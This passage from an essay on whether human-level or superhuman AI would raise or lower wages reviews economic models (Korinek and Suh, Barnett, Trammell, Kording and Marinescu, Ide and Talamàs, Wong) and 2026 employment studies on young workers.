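Even without competition for land, a job might not pay enough to live on. *On comparative advantage and AGI* objects that no economic law guarantees a job for everyone who wants one, or pay above any particular level. At 5 cents an hour, an eight-hour day pays 40 cents, which wouldn't buy a day's food at today's prices. Maxwell Tabarrok used comparative advantage to defend human work in *AGI will not make labor worthless*, but a commenter there says he conceded this point.

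The usual examples of comparative advantage also leave out copying. A country can't quickly double its population, however productive its workers are, but an AI company with spare chips can quickly double its number of AI workers.

### Are people in the same position as horses?

When critics asked Tabarrok why people should do better than horses, he answered that engines were almost perfect substitutes for horses, and that AI won't be one for people. To be a perfect substitute, an AI must replace the same number of people in every job, not just be able to do every job. An AI that does the work of ten programmers, ten mechanics or ten piano teachers would qualify, but one that does the work of a thousand programmers or only two economists would not. If there are many AIs of the second kind, people can do the economics and free the AIs for programming, which makes each person's work more productive.

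Tabarrok points out that people aren't perfect substitutes for each other either. The elasticity of substitution (σ) between workers with and without college degrees is just under 2. In the model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), more AI raises wages if σ between AI and labour is below about 3, and lowers labour's share of income if σ is above 1. If σ between AI and labour were also around 2, workers would therefore earn more but receive a smaller share of income, while at a σ of 4 their wages would fall.

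Horses weren't perfect substitutes for engines, though, because a horse can find its own food, heal its own injuries and steer itself, as commenters pointed out to Tabarrok. Farmers still bought tractors, because a tractor was cheaper for almost every job they had. A relative strength helps a worker only if an employer will pay enough for it.

Restrepo's model helps settle the disagreement. Across the whole economy, AI is an imperfect substitute for people because some jobs take more compute than others. But within any one job it is a perfect substitute, which is enough to limit the wage. A worker who moves to the job where AI needs the most compute can raise her pay only to that job's limit. Today's elasticities come from an economy with many jobs that machines can't do, so they are a poor guide to wages once machines can do every job.

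Tabarrok also argues that people can use new technology, whereas a horse can't drive a tractor. This difference is why farmers prospered while horses disappeared. But a human-level AI could drive the tractor too, so a better tool would raise the limit on wages only if it helped people more than it helped AI.

His own worst case is close to a human-level ceiling. AI would stop getting more intelligent while robots kept improving, and fairly expensive robots would take over many jobs without adding much to invention or growth. He thinks this is possible but unlikely.

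AI is also an imperfect substitute within a job when customers want a person. Chess programs have been unbeatable for years, but people still compete in tournaments. The law may require a human too, as it does for jurors. Restrepo doubts that this protects much work. He imagines an AI therapist that is available at any hour, knows the patient perfectly and never gets tired, and asks who would still insist on a human. He accepts that people watch sport and art partly because humans perform them, but expects this to raise pay for only a few performers, since millions can watch the same champion.

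## Would wages rise or fall, and does the height of the ceiling matter?

The compute bound on wages applies only once AI can do every job. Until then, there would still be some work that only people could do, and their wages could rise a lot before they fell. If AI stopped improving while such work remained, wages might never fall.

### Easy tasks first

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) divide all work into very small tasks and rank them by how much computation a machine needs for each. Walking over rough ground, for example, needs far more computation than adding up a column of figures, although people find it easy. As computing power grows, machines take over more tasks, starting with those that need the least computation. Machines and people are interchangeable within any task that machines can do. Different tasks are complements, so a shortage in one holds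 back the rest.

Suppose there are ten machines for every worker, each as productive as a person at the tasks it can do, and σ between tasks is 0.5. The table sets output and the wage at 1 for an economy in which machines can't do any of the tasks.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 |
| 90% | 11 | 1.2 |
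| 100% | 11 | 1 |

Wages rise at first because machines do the easy tasks in bulk and people can concentrate on the rest. Once machines can do more than 70% of tasks, wages fall because too many workers crowd into the few that remain. At about 91%, each remaining human task has as many workers as each automated task has machines, so a worker is worth no more than a machine, even though people still have 9% of tasks to themselves. If the tasks are stronger complements, with a σ of 0.2, wages keep rising until machines can do about 83% of tasks, then fall 85% by the time machines can do 91%.

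The table keeps the number of machines fixed, though. If machines can do a share s of tasks and their owners keep adding more of them, the wage climbs towards

1 / (1 − s)^(1/(1 − σ))

times its starting level. With a σ of 0.5, that is 4 times when machines can do half of all tasks, 100 times at 90% and 10,000 times at 99%. (Tadepalli's limit on research has the same form, because there too everything waits for the people who do the last few tasks.) At 100% the formula no longer applies, and the wage drops back to 1.

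Wages therefore depend on how fast automation proceeds relative to investment. With the values Korinek and Suh use in their simulations, the stock of machines can grow by 18% a year in the long run. If the share of tasks left to people shrinks by 1% a year, wages grow by 2% a year, much as they have in rich countries over the past century. If it shrinks by 9% a year, wages grow by 18%, the fastest possible rate. At 15%, wages grow by only 6%, and above 18% investment can't keep up and wages collapse. These thresholds assume a return on machines far above today's, so they are more useful as an illustration than as a forecast.

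People can stay in this race forever only if the complexity of human work has no upper limit and enough of that work is very complex. If there is a limit, machines eventually reach it, and wages collapse however much people invest. Korinek and Suh simulate this with full automation after 20 years and after five, the range Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023. In both cases wages collapse before full automation, after about three years in the faster one. In another simulation, AI automates most tasks quickly but leaves a long tail of harder ones. Wages collapse too, but begin to recover around the ninth year, when there are enough machines to make workers scarce again.

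Korinek and Suh cite Carlsmith's work on the brain as a reason to expect a limit on the range of human work. The brain does a finite amount of computation, so an endless range is unlikely unless law or custom keeps machines out of some jobs.

### The median person and the best expert

If AI hit a ceiling partway up the range of human skill, some workers could still do tasks that machines couldn't. Korinek and Suh model this by giving workers different levels of skill, measured by the most complex task each can do. Workers whom machines have overtaken earn only what a machine earns. The others share the remaining tasks, and their pay rises as the number of machines grows.

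If AI stopped at the level of the median person, about half of workers would earn a machine's wage, and only the other half would be able to do the harder tasks, permanently. If those were 20% of all tasks, the wage for doing them could rise towards 25 times its original level. If AI stopped just short of the best experts, a tiny number of people would earn enormous wages. If it stopped at the level of the best expert, there would be no tasks left that only people could do, and everyone would earn a machine's wage.

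In this model, the height of the ceiling matters a great deal up to the level of the best expert. Raising it further doesn't change how work is divided between people and machines, because machines can't take over any more human tasks.

A government could also impose the ceiling. Korinek and Suh work out what would happen if it slowed automation just enough to maximize wage growth. In the 20-year scenario, it would step in from about year 14, and wages would keep growing instead of collapsing. The country would lose little output at first, but eventually it would give up almost all the output it could have had, some of which it could have shared among workers.

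### A hundred times as many workers

Matthew Barnett gets to falling wages by a shorter route, in an essay for Epoch AI. He starts from the production formula with a σ of 1, adding a term T for technology:

Y = T × L^a × K^b

The wage is the output from one more worker, or a × T × L^(a−1) × K^b. Suppose capital receives 35% of income, so b is 0.35 and a is 0.65. If AI adds 99 workers for every human one and the stock of capital stays the same, the wage falls by 80%, to 100^(−0.35) of its old level. If capital also grows a hundredfold, the wage returns to its old level.

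An AI that can take anyone's place in any job adds to labor (L), even if it runs on equipment that a company owns. Until now, machines have mostly added to capital (K), because somebody had to operate them. If AI also belonged in K, a hundredfold increase in K would make wages five times higher.

Barnett thinks companies could add AI workers much faster than they could build railways and factories, but he also expects AI to speed up construction and invention, so he finds it plausible that wages would rise for many years. He is pessimistic about the long run because productivity can't improve for ever. Growth of even 1% a year would multiply it by about 10¹²⁹ in 30,000 years. Once productivity stops improving, more workers and more capital have to share the same land and energy. In the past, wages couldn't stay below the cost of food because workers would have died, but an AI may need less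 energy than a person does. He guesses there is a one in three chance of wages falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. People could still live well on dividends, welfare or charity.

Scarce land lowers wages surprisingly little in his formula. If land receives 5% of income, a hundredfold increase in both workers and capital lowers the wage by only 21%. Lowering it by 80% would take about 10¹⁴ times as many workers and as much capital. But this version of the formula fixes land's share at 5% however scarce land gets. If nothing could easily replace land, its share would grow and wages would fall much sooner. Wages also depend on saving and investment. When Korinek and Suh assume that minerals receive 10% of income, investment eventually stops being worthwhile, and wages peak after about ten years even though human work has no upper limit.

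The economist Philip Trammell argues in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* that many people overlook how much one has to assume to conclude that wages would fall. Full automation would greatly raise output but greatly lower labour's share of it, so wages could rise or fall. For example, suppose output is (√M + √L)², where M is machines and L is people. Machines can produce everything without people, but each still makes the other slightly more productive. With one unit of each, output is 4 and the wage is 2. With 100 units of machines and one of people, output is 121 and the wage is 11, although labour's share has fallen from 50% to 9%.

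If machines and people are perfect substitutes and natural resources aren't scarce, adding more machines doesn't change the wage. Trammell finds that the wage reliably falls only when machines are very close substitutes for people and scarce resources also hold production back. He thinks resource scarcity is a weak constraint at present, because natural resources receive a small share of income. He also disputes the level to which wages fall in Korinek and Suh's work. That level depends on how one models the change from today's economy to one with perfect substitutes, and he says Korinek agreed that their way of modeling it has no particular justification.

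However, Trammell describes a way for wages to fall without a shortage of land. Machines that work alone compete for investment with the tools that people use. Suppose capital gets 35% of the income from work that people do with tools, and fully automated factories become ten times as profitable while the tools stay the same. Investors move their money to the factories until tools are scarce enough to earn the same return, and wages fall by 71%. If the tools improve as fast as the factories, wages rise instead.

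Barnett seems to accept this analysis. In what appears to be his comment under Trammell's post, he says Trammell's conditions are almost exactly the same as his own, though he thinks they are more likely to hold. A human-level ceiling makes close substitution more likely, because AI would match people at all their work, but it doesn't determine how scarce land and tools would be.

### More brains than hands

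Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, think the scarce input will be physical work and equipment. They divide the economy into an intelligence sector, which covers anything people can do remotely, and a physical sector, which covers everything else. Surgery and classroom teaching count as physical because somebody has to be there. Intelligence makes physical work less wasteful, but eventually there is little waste left to remove. A perfect dispatcher can keep every lorry full and on the shortest route, but can't make a lorry hold more. Kording and Marinescu call this intelligence saturation.

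Nobody has measured σ between the two sectors, so they use 0.6, an estimate for labour and capital in American manufacturing. They give physical work a weight of 0.2. If physical output stays fixed, ten times as much intelligence then raises total output 4.4-fold, a hundred times as much raises it 8.7-fold, and the limit is about 11-fold. An 11-fold increase would still transform the economy, so saturation is a much stronger argument against unlimited growth than against drastic change.

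Their evidence for saturation is mixed. Research productivity has fallen by 8–10% a year across many fields, which suggests that adding researchers brings diminishing returns. They also note that the highest earners score slightly lower on cognitive tests than people who earn slightly less, but these people are all fairly similar, so the comparison is weak evidence about machines. In 2024, generative AI saved American workers about 1.4% of their time on average. The saving could be small because more intelligence is of little use, or because the chatbots of 2024 couldn't do most of the work.

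Automation in this model has two opposite effects on wages. AI makes the whole economy more productive, which makes physical work more valuable. It also pushes people out of desk jobs and into physical ones, where they compete with the workers already there. In the baseline simulation, wages rise and then fall as AI takes over more of the intelligence sector.

This hump depends on the model's assumptions. Kording and Marinescu chose two of the weights to illustrate it, and when they raise the weight on physical work from 0.2 to 0.35, wages rise throughout. The baseline also keeps the stock of AI fixed while AI spreads to new tasks. If the stock doubles every six months in their simulations, wages rise and then level off. If it doubles every two years, wages fall only when the two sectors are substitutes. A fall is therefore more likely in this model if developers learn to automate jobs faster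 than they can add computing power.

Robots would end the shortage of manual labor. Kording and Marinescu doubt that this will happen soon, because robots get cheaper much more slowly than AI does. Adjusted for inflation, the average price of an industrial robot fell from over $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025, or about 5% a year. But AI as able as a good engineer might make prices fall faster, and a robot's price doesn't measure how many jobs it can do.

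A modest number of robots would probably help workers, because robots count as physical capital in the model, and doubling physical capital raises the highest wage that workers reach. Robots that could do every physical job would remove both the ceiling on output and the last jobs left for workers. Kording and Marinescu accept that wages would fall to zero if capital could replace all labour, though they call this unlikely. In Restrepo's model, wages would instead equal the cost of replacing a worker. Kording and Marinescu suggest redefining the sectors if robots improve, so that one contains the work that only people can do affordably. That keeps the equations valid, but wages would then depend on how much work was left in that sector.

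### Which workers gain

In the models so far, workers have mostly differed only in whether machines can replace them. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) models how people and AI would work together. Each person can solve a certain share of the problems that come up at work. Someone who gets stuck can ask a more knowledgeable colleague, who has to spend time on the request whether or not she knows the answer. AI is plentiful and can either attempt problems or advise on them.

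The table uses one of their examples, in which people's knowledge is spread evenly from none of the problems to all of them, and each request takes half as long as attempting a problem. Wages are measured in problems solved.

| | Person who can solve none | Person who can solve 85% | Person who can solve all |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.36 | 1.00 | 1.58 |
| AI that can solve 42.5% | 0.27 | 1.48 | 2.00 |
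| AI that can solve 85% | 0.43 | 0.85 | 2.00 |
| AI that can solve all | 0.50 | 0.93 | 1.00 |

A person earns least when AI is exactly as good as she is. Someone who can solve 85% of problems benefits greatly from a mediocre AI, because she can supervise several copies of it. Her pay falls when AI catches up with her, then recovers a little when AI overtakes her, because it can then help with the problems she can't solve.

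The top expert gains from any AI that falls short of her, but loses half her pay when it matches her. The least knowledgeable person gains from a good AI but loses from a mediocre one, which competes for her job and takes up the best advisers' time. So workers would disagree about where they want AI to stop.

Ide and Talamàs also consider AI that can advise people but can't do the work by itself. If such an AI can solve 85% of problems, the least knowledgeable person earns 0.85, twice as much as in the table, because the AI gives her cheap advice without competing with her. Total output is lower, though, because some computing power goes unused. Her gain may explain why studies of AI assistants tend to find the largest benefits for the least skilled workers. Those studies are a poor guide to the effects of AI that can do the job alone.

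Total wages rise in every row of the table. This follows from assuming that there is always another problem worth working on and that solving it takes no land or machinery. If there were more AI than worthwhile problems, everyone less knowledgeable than the AI would be out of work.

The model ranks everyone's knowledge on a single scale, which doesn't suit AI that is very good at some things and poor at others. *The Turing Valley* (Ide and Talamàs, 2026) therefore splits each problem into two parts that need different kinds of knowledge. Suppose a diagnosis requires both medical facts and an understanding of the patient. AI gets the facts right 90% of the time and understands the patient 30% of the time. People manage 50% and 60%, and the two kinds of difficulty are unrelated. AI alone succeeds in 27% of cases, and a team that combines the strengths of both succeeds in 54%.

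If helping with a case takes half as long as handling one, a person in this example earns 0.74 by helping AI with the cases it can't solve. If AI's medical knowledge becomes perfect, the wage rises to 0.86, because a person can fix a larger share of the remaining failures. If instead AI's understanding of patients improves from 30% to 50%, the wage falls to 0.38. Workers gain when AI improves at what it already does better than they do, and lose when it catches up in skills where it was behind them.

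That result depends on combining half a solution from the AI with half from the person. If each can only offer a complete answer, better understanding of patients can raise wages too. Ide and Talamàs say nobody has established which kind of teamwork is more common. They also treat all people as identical in this model, so it can't show which workers would gain.

### Experience that leaves no record

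People may permanently keep some work, however cheap computing becomes, if AI can never learn the skills it requires. In *The Skill Content of AI*, Wong (2026) argues that AI can't learn skills that come from living through a situation, such as noticing that a pupil has stopped listening or knowing how to give a patient bad news, because people write down what they did but the experience that guided them never enters any dataset.

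In Wong's model, AI has none of this experience, so it produces nothing in tasks where experience complements other knowledge. As AI makes everything else cheaper, people spend more of their money on these tasks, and the wage for experience rises. Similarly, healthcare and education have become more expensive relative to consumer goods because they are hard to produce with less labour.

Wong opens with IKEA, whose chatbot was soon handling about 47% of customer inquiries. IKEA retrained 8,500 call-centre workers as interior designers who advise customers remotely. Wong takes this as a sign that AI can replace only one of two seemingly similar jobs. But a remote designer learns about customers from what they say and show her, and a company could record nearly all of that. AI could then learn which suggestions customers liked without knowing what it feels like to make a suggestion.

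The main weakness in Wong's argument is that it gives a reason why AI trained on text would be slow to learn some jobs, but doesn't show that cameras, sensors and practice could never supply what is missing. Employers pay for a person's response to a situation, and the inner experience behind it matters only if nothing else can produce an equally good response. If some work will always need humans, AI will not reach human level in every kind of work, and workers will be in the position of those above the machines in Korinek and Suh's ranking.

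### Better than people, or only cheaper

Most of the ways wages could fall require only that AI matches people and is cheap and plentiful. The collapse at full automation happens once AI can do the last human task, even if only adequately. In Barnett's formula, ten million AIs that each do the work of ten people have the same effect as a hundred million that each do the work of one. The compute bound works the same way. A ceiling at the level of the best expert would therefore give workers very little protection.

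Superhuman ability matters more for jobs that a society might reserve for humans even when machines could do them. Korinek and Suh give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. Defendants would lose nothing by having human judges if AI judges were only as fair, but they would have a good reason to object if AI judges were clearly fairer. So people might keep some of these jobs if AI stopped at human level but lose them if it became superhuman.

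AI that surpassed people might also be better for wages in some ways. It could find new sources of energy, or ways to grow more food on less land, and so ease the shortages that make Barnett pessimistic about the long run. Korinek and Suh find that automating research can raise wages even after they have collapsed, because each worker becomes more productive. That simulation doesn't require superhuman researchers, and a very large number of human-level ones might be enough. But if some discoveries need an idea that no human-level mind can have, a ceiling at human level would mean that workers still had to compete with AI but missed some of its benefits.

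If physical work is the main constraint, the difference between human-level and superhuman AI shrinks again. In Kording and Marinescu's formula, adding more intelligence has very little effect once ordinary intelligence is abundant. Superhuman AI would then matter mostly because it could bring cheap, capable robots sooner.

### Jobs in 2026

AI has not yet caused a general fall in employment. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026) that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France reports in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026) that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations than in others since late 2022, but it found no discernible fall in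 the total number of people employed.

Statistics Canada, however, found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, November 2026). It also found that young people were being hired less often for jobs with little exposure to AI, so something else, such as a weak economy, must explain at least part of the Canadian decline. The American and French comparisons between more and less exposed jobs account for causes that affect all young workers equally, but not for a separate slump in, say, software companies.

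The American and French findings fit the case in Ide and Talamàs's table where a mediocre AI competes with the least knowledgeable workers, but only in part. Experienced workers should gain in that case, yet Wong cites studies that found essentially no change in the earnings of senior workers in exposed occupations up to 2024. Employers can also easily stop hiring young people, so the same pattern could appear if they were merely waiting to see what AI could do.

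Wong shows that common measures of a job's exposure to AI mostly capture how much thinking the job involves. They put nurses and primary-school teachers close to office clerks and paralegals, although AI may replace the clerks and only assist the nurses. An average across all these jobs could hide large effects in opposite directions.

Kording and Marinescu offer a more specific check, because in the simplest version of their model, automation can lower wages only if it moves workers from the intelligence sector into the physical one. They cite 2025 research that found food preparation and similar work was making up a shrinking share of employment, because companies that didn't use AI were growing more slowly. If that is still true, their model implies that automation should be raising wages for now. None of the three 2026 studies measures this shift directly. They mainly cover hiring and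 employment, whereas these models mostly assume that everyone finds work and predict wages.

We could not yet learn much about a ceiling even from good data on pay. In the example from Korinek and Suh's model, wages keep rising until machines can do 70% of all tasks, and they rise at first whether AI stops there or goes on to do everything.
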